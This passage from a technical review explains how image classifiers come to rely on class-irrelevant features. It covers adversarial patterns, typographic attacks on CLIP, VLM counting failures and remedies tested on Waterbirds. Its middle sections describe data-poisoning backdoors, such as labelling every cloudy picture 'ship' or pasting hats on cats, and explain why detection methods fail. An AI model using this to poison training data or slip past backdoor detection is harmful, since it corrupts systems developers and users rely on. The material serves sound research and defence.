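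They then try to show that ordinary elephant photographs contain such a trigger. Suppose one photograph has a score of 1 for "elephant" and 0.5 for "cat". Dividing both scores by 0.5 gives 2 and 1, and "elephant" is still the highest. The scores now look like those of a cat picture with a trigger in it, because the 2 could be made up of 1.2 from a trigger and 0.8 from weaker features.

But the division only restates that the network recognises the elephant. On the original scale, adding the trigger to the cat photograph raises "elephant" by 0.6, from 0.2 to 0.8, which is still below the 1 for "cat". The argument therefore also assumes that a small pattern can carry enough evidence to outweigh another object, and that it keeps its strength in a picture where it doesn't belong. The algebra doesn't show whether this is true, and only experiments can.

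### How often the patterns work

Ge and colleagues computed patterns using networks they had trained themselves, then added them to test images for 79 other networks, all trained normally. The attack success rate is the share of altered images that a network assigns to the chosen class.

| Dataset | Networks | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | 98.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (small pictures in 100 classes) | 18 | 97.5% |
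| GTSRB (road signs) | 14 | 91.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14 | 95.0% |
| ImageNet | 15 | 70.3% |

The ImageNet figure uses a looser criterion than the others because it counts an attack as successful if the chosen class is among the network's top five predictions. When the chosen class had to be the top prediction, the rates ranged from 14.8% to 59.5% and averaged about 43%. For one ResNet, the rate rose from 53.8% to 98.6% when the researchers had access to the network itself. Much of a pattern's strength can therefore depend on the particular network, even when the training data are the same.

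The rates also depend on the target class. In another test, with ten target classes from CIFAR-100, the rates for individual networks ranged from 19.7% to 98.6%. Ge and colleagues suggest that some classes, such as "airplane" in CIFAR-10, have more distinctive features.

They also printed 100 altered CIFAR-10 images, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to ten networks. The photographs fooled these networks 68.2% of the time on average. The average across their longer list of 18 networks was 63.5%, and one of those was fooled only 21% of the time. Because they printed whole pictures, the test doesn't show that a sticker on a real object would work.

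### Whether people would recognise the class

According to Ge and colleagues, the patterns contain visual features of the chosen class. Their best evidence that the patterns reflect the data is that patterns computed from one half of the CIFAR-10 training set fooled a network trained on the other half 93.9% of the time (75.8% for CIFAR-100). The patterns must therefore reflect something that different pictures of a class share. This need not be the object itself, since many hummingbird pictures also show a feeder.

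Twenty volunteers looked at 50 altered images. When the pattern was at full strength, they noticed it in almost every image but still named the original object 94.2% of the time. An attacker would want this result, but it does not support the claim that the patterns show the chosen class. Showing people the patterns alone and asking what they see would test that claim more directly.

Results from adversarially trained networks are evidence against the claim. These networks rely mainly on features that survive small changes, which should include visible parts such as ears and trunks. If the patterns consisted of such parts, they should fool these networks too, but they fooled seven of them, trained on CIFAR-100, only 5.6% to 33.8% of the time. The comparison isn't perfect, because Ge and colleagues computed the patterns on ordinary networks, which may represent the same parts differently.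 Still, it suggests that the patterns depend partly on detail that means nothing to people.

### Patterns for whole classes

Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, had already found patterns of this kind in clean networks and examined what they look like. For each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and 50 ImageNet classes, they searched a photograph for a small set of pixels that, when copied onto pictures of other classes, would make a ResNet-50 predict that class.

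The measure of a pattern's predictive power was the share of other pictures it converted to the class, divided by the network's accuracy on real pictures of the class. A value of 1 means that the network predicted the class as often for other pictures with the pattern as for real pictures of the class.

| Share of the image covered | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| 3% | 0.26 | 0.32 |
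| 5% | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.94 |

Some patterns triggered a class more reliably than real examples of it did. The network recognised only 26% of real chains, but a pattern covering 10% of the image made it classify about 69% of other pictures as "chain". A search can therefore find patterns stronger than the features in a typical photograph, as the argument of Ge and colleagues requires. This also means that a successful attack doesn't prove that an ordinary chain or trunk would be strong enough to force a prediction.

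Many of the patterns contained recognisable shapes, such as several acorns or ants in different places. Zhao and colleagues think the network learns objects at several positions because their positions vary across the training pictures. Shapes appeared even when the search started from a plain white image, which has no object to copy.

Scattered pixels mattered as well as shapes. When the researchers made the search favour smooth patterns, which removed these pixels, predictive power fell from 0.61 to 0.30 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.62 to 0.27 on ImageNet. They also cut out the regions that a heatmap highlighted in real photographs and pasted them onto other pictures. These regions had little predictive power, although they covered 10% of the image. The patterns therefore seem to be only partly class-related, combining visible shapes with scattered pixels that a person would call noise.

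Both studies also followed networks through training on CIFAR-10. Ge and colleagues made heatmaps after 3, 5, 50 and 150 passes through the data, when their network was 53.7%, 64.5%, 86.8% and 94.9% accurate. By the fifth pass, the heatmaps covered the object more than the background. The patterns Zhao and colleagues found developed more slowly, from horizontal and vertical strokes after three passes to joined strokes after five, simple object shapes after ten, and more detailed shapes after 50 and 100.

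Together, these results suggest that a network may respond to the object's region before it has learned the object's shape. But the heatmaps come from a few examples, and a network may still depend on the background even when its heatmap highlights the object.

### Pasting in a real object

A stricter test of the argument is to paste part of an ordinary photograph into an image, with no computed pattern. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021) calls this a copy/paste attack. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* (2022) tried 50,000 natural images as patches on an ImageNet network, and only 6.9% produced the chosen class at least half the time.

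The method worked less well when the original and chosen classes were unrelated. In that test, 54% of the patches worked on at least one picture, but the paper reports no known natural image that could force a class regardless of what the original picture showed. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) describes printable, computed patches that can do this, making classifiers ignore the rest of a scene and report a chosen class.

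Patches computed to force a prediction often look like the predicted class. In *Meta Adversarial Training against Universal Patches* (2021), patches resembling an orange and a ladybird made networks misclassify a chimpanzee, although a person would very likely still call it a chimpanzee. A real class-related feature can thus outweigh some objects, as some backgrounds can, but forcing the prediction on almost any image seems to require an exaggerated version of the feature.

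### When the object changes and the answer does not

In an ordinary adversarial attack, the network's output changes while the correct label stays the same. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) studied the reverse, in which the correct label changes but the output doesn't. A classifier needs some invariance to give the same label to elephants in different poses, but the invariance is excessive if the output is still "elephant" when the picture shows a dog.

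To find such cases, the researchers built a network that can run backwards. It converts an image into an equally long list of numbers and uses only some of them, the class scores, to classify it. No information is lost, so the network can turn the list back into the image. They combined the class scores from one photograph with all the other numbers from a second, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 ImageNet classes as it gave the first.

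This network was otherwise an ordinary classifier, with an error rate on ImageNet of 29.5%, compared with 30.4% for ResNet-18. Jacobsen and colleagues also produced the failure in ResNet-152, which can't be run backwards, by altering images until the network gave them nearly the same scores as other images. Such images are artificial, so the experiments don't show how often the failure occurs in ordinary photographs.

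The network still contained the information needed for the right answer. On handwritten digits, a separate classifier that used only the numbers left out of the network's own scores did better than those scores.

Jacobsen and colleagues blame the standard loss. Once the trunk alone gives "elephant" a high score, little training signal remains to make the network learn the tusks too. Giving the trunk more weight could lower the remaining loss just as well.

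Mutual information expresses this more generally. Let S be the class scores, N the leftover numbers, X the image and Y the label. For a network that loses no information,

I(X;Y) = I(S;Y) + I(N;Y|S).

The last term is the information N adds about the label once S is known. If the trunk determines the label and S records the trunk, this term is zero, even if N records tusks that would determine the label equally well. Nothing in training then makes S record the tusks too. The problem appears only when the trunk and the rest of the animal indicate different labels.

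The researchers tested this explanation on handwritten digits by adding a single pixel whose position indicated the class. A ResNet made no errors on the training images but misclassified 73.8% of the test images, which had the digits but not the pixel. In another version, the background texture indicated the class during training but was random in testing, and the test error rate was 87.8%. In both versions, a class-irrelevant feature was enough to make the network neglect the digit.

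They then added a second classifier that predicted the class from the leftover numbers, and a loss that trained the main network to make those predictions fail. For the reversible network, this reduced the error rate from 57.1% to 34.7% without the pixel and from 73.7% to 60.0% with random textures. The improvement supports their explanation, but the remaining errors show that the new loss only partly solved the problem. Their proof that the method preserves all the information about the class also does not cover features that indicate the class only in combination, such as an animal's brightness and the lighting.

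Training a network to resist small changes to an image can make it more likely to miss changes in what the image shows. Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, reports that networks trained this way were more vulnerable to this failure than undefended ones. A network that learns to keep its answer under every small change will also keep it when a small change alters what the image shows.

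### Written words and extra legs

*Not What You Asked For* (2026) recounts the discovery by Goh and colleagues that a handwritten label on an object can make CLIP, a model that combines images and text, name whatever is written on the label. The word is class-irrelevant because it is not part of the object, but CLIP correctly learned that words in a picture often indicate what the picture is about.

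*SCAM* (2025) tests this with real photographs of objects beside misleading words, paired with photographs of the same scenes without the words. *Not What You Asked For* reports that the words reduced accuracy by an average of 26% across 99 models.

In November 2026, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* identified the parts of several CLIP models that read text and reduced their attention to the image patches. This improved object classification under typographic attacks, which add misleading text to an image, by up to 46.9% and lowered accuracy on general image tasks by at most 1%. The models had evidently detected the object, but the word had more influence on their predictions.

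The reverse failure occurs in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) tested five leading models on altered versions of familiar subjects, such as an animal with an extra leg or an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. The models answered every question about the unaltered subjects correctly, but averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones. About 76% of their answers matched what is usually true of the subject. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 points, so the background had encouraged the familiar answer.

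When an animal has an extra leg, the correct answer to "How many legs?" changes, but the model's answer often doesn't. This is not quite the failure Jacobsen and colleagues described, because the animal still belongs to the same class.

*CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on 554 pairs of ordinary and altered pictures. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones, while people scored 98.9% and 97.5%. In 77% of their errors on altered pictures, the models gave the usual number of parts. They were more likely to do this when a part was missing than when there was an extra one.

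Poor counting can't easily explain so many errors of one kind. Alzahrani and colleagues also replaced names such as "parrot" with "animal" in the questions, and the results hardly changed, so the models must have recognised the subject from the picture. One model gave the parts to be counted 35% more attention when it answered correctly than when it answered wrongly. Increasing the attention to these parts raised average accuracy by 3.3 points across the 14 models with public weights. This suggests that some of the evidence was available but unused, like the leftover numbers in the reversible network.

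The main test ran the models without step-by-step reasoning. Switching it on in four of them raised accuracy by only 3.8 points on average.

Sun, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing What Is Actually There*, found that GPT-5's accuracy fell from 78.3% on ordinary pictures to 46.7% on altered ones, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 70.7% to 46.6%. Their questions first reminded the models of what is usually true, which makes the test harsher than everyday use. Cropped and enlarged views of the altered part helped these two models, but had little effect on several models with public weights or made them less accurate.

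## How altered training data turn an irrelevant feature into a predictive one

Someone who can alter the training data can choose which features a network learns, instead of relying on the ones it learns from clean photographs. They can make a class-irrelevant feature predictive by changing some of the labels or adding something to some of the images, without changing the training program.

### One label for every cloudy picture

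Suppose a collection has 1,000 pictures in each of ten classes, one of which is "ship", and 50 pictures in each class show a cloudy sky. Clouds are then independent of the class. If someone then labels all 500 cloudy pictures "ship", that label applies to every cloudy picture and only 10% of the others. The mutual information between clouds and label rises from zero to about 0.15 bits.

Rong and colleagues (2024) give the cloudy sky as an example in *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks*. They point out that companies often pay outsiders to label images and regard a few wrong labels as harmless. That assumption is more reasonable when the errors are random. If the 500 pictures mislabelled "ship" were a mix of cloudy and clear scenes with nothing in common, a network could fit them only by memorising them. When all 500 are cloudy, the network can fit them with one simple rule, that a cloudy sky means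 "ship", and it learns this rule like any other cue.

The rule also applies to ordinary test pictures, which come from the same source and sometimes show clouds. If 5% of the test pictures are cloudy and a tenth of those show ships, a network that always follows the rule mislabels 4.5% of the test set because of the clouds. A developer might not notice such a small drop in clean accuracy. Accuracy on cloudy pictures alone would be only 10%, but few people would think to test those separately.

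Rong and colleagues tested the idea on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, using three combinations of dataset and network. In all three, the network gave the chosen label to most unmodified test images that had the chosen property. Overall accuracy fell slightly, and fell further as the share of wrong labels grew.

*Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives three conditions for a property to work well: it must already occur in the images, images with it must be easy to tell from images without it, and it should have little to do with the correct class. Class-irrelevant features are especially suitable because a property that overlaps with the features of the real classes would interfere with ordinary classification and lower accuracy more.

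Xu and colleagues also note that the drop in accuracy need not equal the share of wrong labels, because it depends on the rule the network learns. For example, a network that relies on the clouds only when the object is hard to recognise would misclassify fewer cloudy pictures.

### Hats, tennis balls and antlers

More often, an attacker adds a trigger to the images. In a standard example, the attacker pastes a red square onto 1% of the training images and labels them all "dog". Many defences treat such images as outliers and try to remove them with statistical methods. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that this approach is wrong. Statisticians can identify outliers reliably when they know something about the rest of the data, such as that it follows a bell curve, but nobody has a comparable description of photographs. Without one, Khaddaj and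 colleagues argue, a defence can't distinguish a planted trigger from a natural feature.

A trigger can look natural. In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto the cats in ImageNet, left the labels unchanged, and trained a classifier. Adding a hat to pictures from other classes then shifted the classifier's predictions towards "cat". A collection with many cats in hats could come from an attacker or from people who dress up their cats. If the images and labels are identical in both cases, a detection program that receives nothing else must give the same answer.

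Their other two examples involve no tampering with the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball", and they cite a study in which adding antlers to CIFAR-10 pictures made networks more likely to classify them as "deer". By most definitions, the tennis ball would count as a backdoor trigger. Antlers, which are related to the class "deer", can shift a prediction in the same way as a hat, which is unrelated to the class "cat".

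The pasted hats are only somewhat realistic, as Khaddaj and colleagues acknowledge, so a program that looks for signs of pasting might find them. But such a program would rely on an assumption about how attackers edit images, and their claim is only that every defence needs some assumption. They describe four that existing defences make, each of which can fail:

| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
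| Triggered and clean images form separate groups in the network's internal numbers | The attacker knows about the defence and makes the groups overlap |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
| Triggered images don't help the network to classify clean ones | The attacker adds the trigger but keeps the correct labels |
| Features shared by many images are enough for good accuracy | Important features occur in only a few images |

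The argument is based on examples, but a later theorem supports it. In *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) proved that no method can detect backdoors without assumptions about the attacker, unless the data can take only very few values. They add that detection can still work in specific situations.

### Searching for the strongest feature

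Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption of their own, which is that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. In their definition, a feature is a property that an image either has or lacks, and its support is the set of training images that have it. They measure how well a network does on an image by its margin, the score of the class on the image's label minus the highest score of any other class. Let g(k) be the average margin on images with the feature when exactly k training images have it, not counting the image being tested. The feature's strength is

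s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or how much one more example raises the margin. If the average margin on cats in hats is 2.00 with 100 such cats in the training set and 2.03 with 101, the strength of the hat at k = 100 is 0.03. Another picture of a rare dog breed helps a network a lot with that breed, so the breed's features are strong. Another picture with grass in it changes little, so grass is weak in this sense, even if it predicts the class well.

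Khaddaj and colleagues assume that the trigger is stronger than any other feature with equally large support, when a fixed fraction of that support is in the training set. They give two reasons. First, a network trained without the trigger does badly on triggered images (as judged by the attacker's label), and one trained with it does well, so the margin must rise steeply at some point as triggered images are added to the training set. Second, any stronger feature would itself make a better trigger, so there would be no reason for a detector to flag the planted one instead.

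Because nobody can list every feature in a dataset and measure its strength, Khaddaj and colleagues estimated how much each training image affects the network's margin on every other image. They trained 100,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and used the results to calculate a weight for each pair of images. The strength of a feature is roughly the average weight that images with the feature have on one another, minus the average weight that images without the feature have on images with it.

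Finding the trigger therefore means finding the group of images that most strongly support one another's labels. Khaddaj and colleagues proved that this group is exactly the set of triggered images if the weights are accurate enough and the trigger is sufficiently stronger than every other feature. An exact search would take too long, so their program starts with a random group and swaps images in and out as long as this improves the result. It runs this search 1,000 times for each of several group sizes. They then delete the images the program selects most often, usually 10% of the dataset, and train a new network.

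They tested this on eight versions of two common attacks. The networks classified between 10.7% and 75.6% of triggered images correctly without a defence, and 83% to 85% after the deletions. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by 1.6 to 3.3 points, probably because many of the deleted images were clean. An earlier method did slightly better on triggered images in six of the eight tests, but it reached only 71.3% in one test where the new method reached 84.7%.

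The assumption failed in one test, in which 5% of the images had the trigger. Half of the dataset already contained so many triggered images that adding more had no effect, so the trigger's measured strength was close to zero. The estimated strengths separated triggered images from clean ones with an AUC of only 0.61, where 0.5 is chance. The margin must rise steeply at some number of triggered examples, but that number may be much smaller than the one at which the method measures strength. When Khaddaj and colleagues trained the networks on 30% of the data instead of half, the AUC rose to 0.99. But they found the problem by examining a trigger they already knew, which a defender couldn't do without knowing the trigger.

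The method also doesn't show whether anyone planted the feature it finds. In a clean dataset, it would still select some group of images, perhaps those of a rare dog breed, and deleting them would remove useful examples.

### Looking for triggers in a trained network

Other researchers look for planted triggers in the network itself, using programs that search for a small patch that makes the network confuse one class with another. The programs treat such a patch as a sign of a backdoor, but such patches often work on clean networks too. *EX-RAY* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a clean network that misclassified 78% of hummingbird pictures when a patch resembling the eyes and beak of a junco, a small bird, was added to them.

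The EX-RAY method treats a patch as natural if it consists of the features that distinguish the two classes. It looks for the smallest set of internal units for which swapping values between hummingbird and junco pictures also swaps the network's answers. It then does the same for hummingbird pictures with and without the patch. If the two sets largely overlap, the patch is probably natural.

In one test with 276 tampered networks and 552 clean ones, a scanner flagged 254 of the tampered networks but also 218 of the clean ones. With EX-RAY added, it flagged 198 tampered networks and 19 clean ones. Across all the main tests, EX-RAY removed 78 to 100% of the false alarms but missed up to 30% of the tampered networks that the scanner had found.

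EX-RAY treats a pattern that changes a network's output from one class to another as a natural feature if it resembles the real differences between the classes, and as a planted trigger if it doesn't. In one tampered network, the trigger was a red polygon, and a red border was also one of the main differences between the two classes, so EX-RAY misclassified the trigger as a natural feature. In a clean network, two classes were so similar that an arbitrary pattern could make the network confuse them. This pattern didn't resemble the real differences between them, so EX-RAY misclassified it as a planted trigger.

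EX-RAY doesn't refute the argument of Khaddaj and colleagues, because it uses outside information. It needs some clean images of every class, and it assumes that a planted trigger differs from the normal features of the target class. It would probably flag a hat on a cat as a planted trigger, but it might treat a feeder in hummingbird pictures as a normal feature, because clean hummingbird pictures often show feeders.

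Liu and colleagues also found that natural triggers were harder to remove. They retrained five clean and five tampered networks on correctly labeled images that contained the triggers, then measured how large a trigger had to be to work. The average size rose from 25.8 to 60.2 for natural triggers, with a 2.8-point drop in accuracy, and from 19 to 97 for planted ones, with a 1.0-point drop. The networks may also have needed the natural features for ordinary classification, which would explain the difference, but ten networks are too few to be sure.

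In *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (March 2026), Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues examined how networks represent planted triggers. They ran each network on pairs of images that differed only in the trigger, and averaged the difference in the network's internal numbers at a given layer. This average is a direction, a fixed pattern of changes that the trigger causes. Adding it to the internal numbers for clean images made the networks give the attacker's label 93.7% of the time on average.

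They also removed the direction from the networks' weights. If r is the direction, scaled to length 1, and W is a table of weights, the new table is

W − r rᵀ W

which leaves the layer unable to produce any output along r. Across 33 networks, this reduced the average attack success rate from 97.7% to 6.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. The backdoor survived in only one type of attack on one dataset, where the trigger was a picture blended into the whole image.

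These results suggest that a network represents a planted trigger much as it represents other things it has learned, since researchers had already found such directions for many ordinary concepts. Two of the faint triggers also behaved like the non-robust features in clean data. Small adversarial changes that pushed a clean image into the attacker's class tended to move the network's internal numbers in the trigger's direction.

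However, finding the direction requires knowing the trigger, so the method isn't a practical defence. Karayalçin and colleagues also tried to detect backdoors from the weights alone. This worked well for some faint triggers spread across the image, but not for visible patches.

### A pattern on every image

A backdoor usually involves altering only a small share of the images. Some researchers have instead altered every image, adding a different pattern for each class, so that others can't train useful networks on photographs taken from the web without permission. They call the result unlearnable data. People can still recognise the objects, and the labels are correct, but each pattern predicts its class perfectly. A network that relies on the patterns does badly on photographs without them.

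Kim and Sandoval-Segura (2024), in *Learning From Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets*, tested whether networks trained on such data had learned the patterns instead of the objects. They used four versions of CIFAR-10. One blurs each class's images differently, one changes a single pixel, one adds faint noise, and one adds a faint grid. After training a network on each version, they tested it on new images to which they had added the pattern of the image's own class, the pattern of the next class in the list, or a random pattern. A network that used only the pattern would be right 100% of the time in the first case, 0% in the second and 10% in the third.

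| Pattern on the test image | Blur | One pixel | Faint noise | Faint grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own class | 93.17% | 86.33% | 100% | 99.99% |
| The next class | 6.38% | 0.86% | 0% | 0.25% |
| Random class | 14.88% | 12.41% | 10.40% | 10.42% |

The second row is the most informative. A network that recognised objects could also do well when the pattern matched the class, but it shouldn't get almost every image wrong when the pattern belongs to another class, such as a cat with the pattern for "deer". The random patterns add little evidence, because they match the correct class a tenth of the time and a wrong class otherwise. For the blurred data, we would expect about 15% accuracy with random patterns from the first two rows alone.

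The network trained on blurred images still learned a little about the objects in them. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images it was 23.25% accurate, better than guessing but far below the 94.34% of a network trained on clean data. On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, the corresponding figures were 2.68% and 81.76%.

Kim and Sandoval-Segura then weakened the link between blur and class. During training, they sharpened each image by a random amount and removed its finest detail, so that images of the same class no longer shared the same blur. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images rose from 23.25% to 78.53%. Random sharpening alone gave 29.01%, and removing detail alone gave 37.48%. The blurred images therefore contained enough information to recognise the objects, but the network made little use of it while the blur predicted the class.

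Zhang, Xia and colleagues conclude in *SoK*, a survey from May 2026, that such patterns don't reliably prevent unauthorised training. They tested six methods, including the single pixel. A ResNet-18 trained on the altered CIFAR-10 images was 9 to 33% accurate on ordinary ones, compared with 94.5% after training on clean data. On 100 ImageNet classes, accuracy was 6 to 57%, compared with 63.4% after training on clean data, so some methods gave hardly any protection. The results also depended on the type of network, the share of images with a pattern, and whether training included random changes to the images.

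The survey also describes the protection as shallow. A search program found small changes to a trained network's weights that restored much of its accuracy on ordinary images, especially on the CIFAR datasets. A network that seems to recognise only the patterns may therefore have weights quite close to those of one that recognises the objects.

### The same process in clean data

In unlearnable data, the object and the pattern both predict the label, but people would say that only the object belongs to the class. The networks used the pattern, probably because it was easier to learn, like the simple features in the experiments of Shah and colleagues. The network trained on images whose blur no longer matched the classes used the objects instead. Whether a network uses a feature therefore depends on how the feature correlates with the labels, not on whether people think it belongs to the class.

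An irrelevant feature can also become predictive without anyone altering the data. If most photographs of fish are taken in water, water becomes a pattern specific to the class "fish". A search for tampering would find nothing wrong with these photographs, but a network trained on them could still mistake empty water for a fish.

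## Making models rely less on class-irrelevant features, and the cost

Researchers have changed the loss, the last layer, the training images, the internal features and the type of model to stop networks from classifying empty water as a fish. These methods differ mainly in what someone has to know about the shortcut beforehand, and most of them reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Adversarial training also reduces that accuracy, but it doesn't make networks less dependent on backgrounds.

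### The Waterbirds test

The usual test is Waterbirds, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made by pasting photographed birds onto pictures of land or water. The classifier has to tell waterbirds from landbirds. The 4,795 training images form four groups:

| | On land | On water |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

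The background matches the bird in 95% of these images, so a rule that uses only the background is 95% accurate. But it misclassifies every landbird on water and every waterbird on land, so its worst-group accuracy, which is its accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 0%.

Average accuracy hardly reflects accuracy on the rare groups. Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training images, so waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the average.

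### Weighting the worst-served group

Ordinary training minimises the average loss over all images. In the same paper, Sagawa and colleagues minimised the loss of whichever group was doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of (average loss in group g)

The training program keeps a weight for each group. After drawing an image, it raises the weight of that image's group by a factor that grows with the image's loss, rescales all the weights to add up to 1, and multiplies the network's update by that group's weight. Groups with high losses soon dominate the updates. Someone has to label the background of every training image, but not of the images the network classifies later.

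At first the method helped less than hoped, because the network memorised the training images. Once every group's training loss is close to zero, no group stands out as the worst. Worst-group accuracy on test images was 76.9%, compared with 60.0% for ordinary training. A much stronger penalty on large weights prevented this memorisation and raised worst-group accuracy to 84.6%. With the same penalty, ordinary training's worst-group accuracy fell to 21.3%, because the network could no longer fit all the training images and fitted the rare groups poorly.

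After further tuning, worst-group accuracy was 91.4% with group weighting and 63.7% with ordinary training, while average accuracy was 93.5% and 97.0%, respectively. A simpler method, which draws images from all four groups equally often, reached 88.0% in the worst group and 95.1% on average, so it achieved most of the gain in worst-group accuracy while losing about half as much average accuracy.

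### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks that fail on Waterbirds can encode the birds well but give the background too much weight in their last layer. An ordinary network's worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7% when they showed it the same birds on plain grey. For a network that had never seen a bird on the wrong background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. Group weighting changes the whole network, on the mostly mistaken assumption that a network that fails on Waterbirds has learned the wrong features.

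Kirichenko and colleagues therefore train a network in the ordinary way, discard its last layer, and train a new one on a small set of images in which the four groups are equally large. Only this small set needs group labels. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. For recognizing blond hair in celebrity photographs, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%, while average accuracy fell from 95.3% to 91.3%.

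They also revisited the pictures of Shah and colleagues, in which networks used a handwritten digit and ignored a car or truck. A new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as well as a network trained on vehicles alone when the digit matched the class in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, but not when it matched in all of them.

The Waterbirds networks had an advantage because they had already been trained on ImageNet and had probably learned features that help identify birds. In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) retrained the last layers of two networks on images with altered shortcuts. One, first trained on ImageNet, reached a worst-group accuracy of 95.7% on a version of Waterbirds. The other, trained from scratch on small pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts, reached only 19.0%. It had apparently never learned to represent the animals well, so the new last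 layer had few useful features to draw on.

### Training images without exceptions

Group weighting and last-layer retraining both need some images of birds on the wrong background. If every waterbird in the collection is on water and every landbird is on land, the background predicts the label as well as the bird does, and no weighting of the images can separate the two.

One solution is to create the missing images. Training on randomised backgrounds is an old idea, but it usually requires an exact outline of every object. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, needed only rough outlines for a few images. They divided each of 287 Waterbirds images into a 16-by-16 grid and had each square marked as bird or background. A small network learned from these squares to find the bird in all the other images, and a second program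 filled the holes where the birds had been. While training the classifier, they resized, moved and rotated each bird and pasted it onto a randomly chosen background.

The table gives worst-group accuracy when the training set did and did not include birds on the wrong background.

| Method | With exceptions | Without exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 74.9% | 33.4% |
| Group weighting | 82.2% | 27.6% |
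| Last-layer retraining | 90.7% | 15.1% |
| Background swapping | over 92.7% | 92.2% |

Group weighting did worse here than in its original test, perhaps because Roder and Schweighofer chose when to stop training by overall accuracy, without looking at the groups. Background swapping raised average accuracy instead of lowering it, to about 95% in both cases, compared with 93.6% and 68.4% for ordinary training. But these averages count every test image equally, so birds on the wrong background affect them much more than they affect the older figures.

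Marking the whole bird matters more than how the holes are filled. When the marked squares missed parts of the bird, accuracy dropped sharply, presumably because pieces of bird stayed in the "background" images. Filling the holes with the picture's average colour lowered accuracy in the worst group by only about 2 points.

Such methods are still needed with large general-purpose models. CLIP, without training on Waterbirds, scored 31.5% in its worst group. Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about images, scored 70.6% when the researchers told it to ignore the background, and much less when they didn't.

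### Penalising reliance on the background

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, from November 2026, changes how the network may use its internal numbers and leaves the training images unchanged. Suppose the last layer receives two numbers, one for the bird and one for the background, each +1 for water and −1 for land. With weights of 1 for the bird and 2 for the background, a waterbird on land gets a score of 1 − 2 = −1, so the classifier calls it a landbird. If the two numbers always agree in training, weights of 3 and 0 fit the training images equally well. A penalty on the square of the background's weight makes training favour 3 and 0, which use only the bird.

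In a real network, the background corresponds to a direction in the internal numbers, like the triggers that Karayalçin and colleagues studied. The researchers found it in the same way, by averaging the difference between the numbers for 64 birds shown on both water and land. In the simplest version of the method, they then added this penalty to the loss:

λ × (change in the score per small step along the background direction)²

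where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Someone must name the unwanted feature and supply pairs of images that differ only in that feature, but no labels for the birds in those pairs.

The researchers trained a network on 2,066 images in which background and bird always matched, then tested it on other birds, each shown on both backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy was 51.6% with ordinary training and 93 to 97.7% with different versions of the penalty applied at the last layer. Since no group scored below 93%, the penalty can't have lowered accuracy on birds with a matching background by more than 7 points.

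When the researchers kept the penalised direction fixed, training moved the background information to a new direction, where the penalty had no effect, so they remeasured the direction at regular intervals during training. The choice of direction also affected worst-group accuracy. With the network's internal features fixed, accuracy was about 90% when they penalised the average difference and about 80% when they penalised the direction found by a trained background detector. A detector may give weight to numbers that only help to cancel disturbances, like the patch of ground in the example of pale and dark animals.

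The same paper also tests a method that doesn't require anyone to name the irrelevant feature. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. The researchers trained a classifier on 576 X-rays showing both a collapsed lung and a drain, and 576 showing neither. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on a balanced set gave 56.0%. An AI agent then rated 120 of the network's internal features by how relevant they were to the disease. Penalising the features it rated least relevant matched or exceeded the 56.0% in several cases.

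This is promising, but the researchers still used drain labels to balance the images from which they calculated the direction and to choose the penalty's settings. The test set also had only 25 patients per group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by 4 points.

### Classifiers that model the whole image

Li, Kumar and Pathak used a generative classifier, which learns what images of each class look like, then chooses the class under which a given image is most likely. They used no group labels, outlines or named features. Because the classifier has to model the whole image, its training signal doesn't fade once the water is enough to predict the class, so it must learn about the bird as well.

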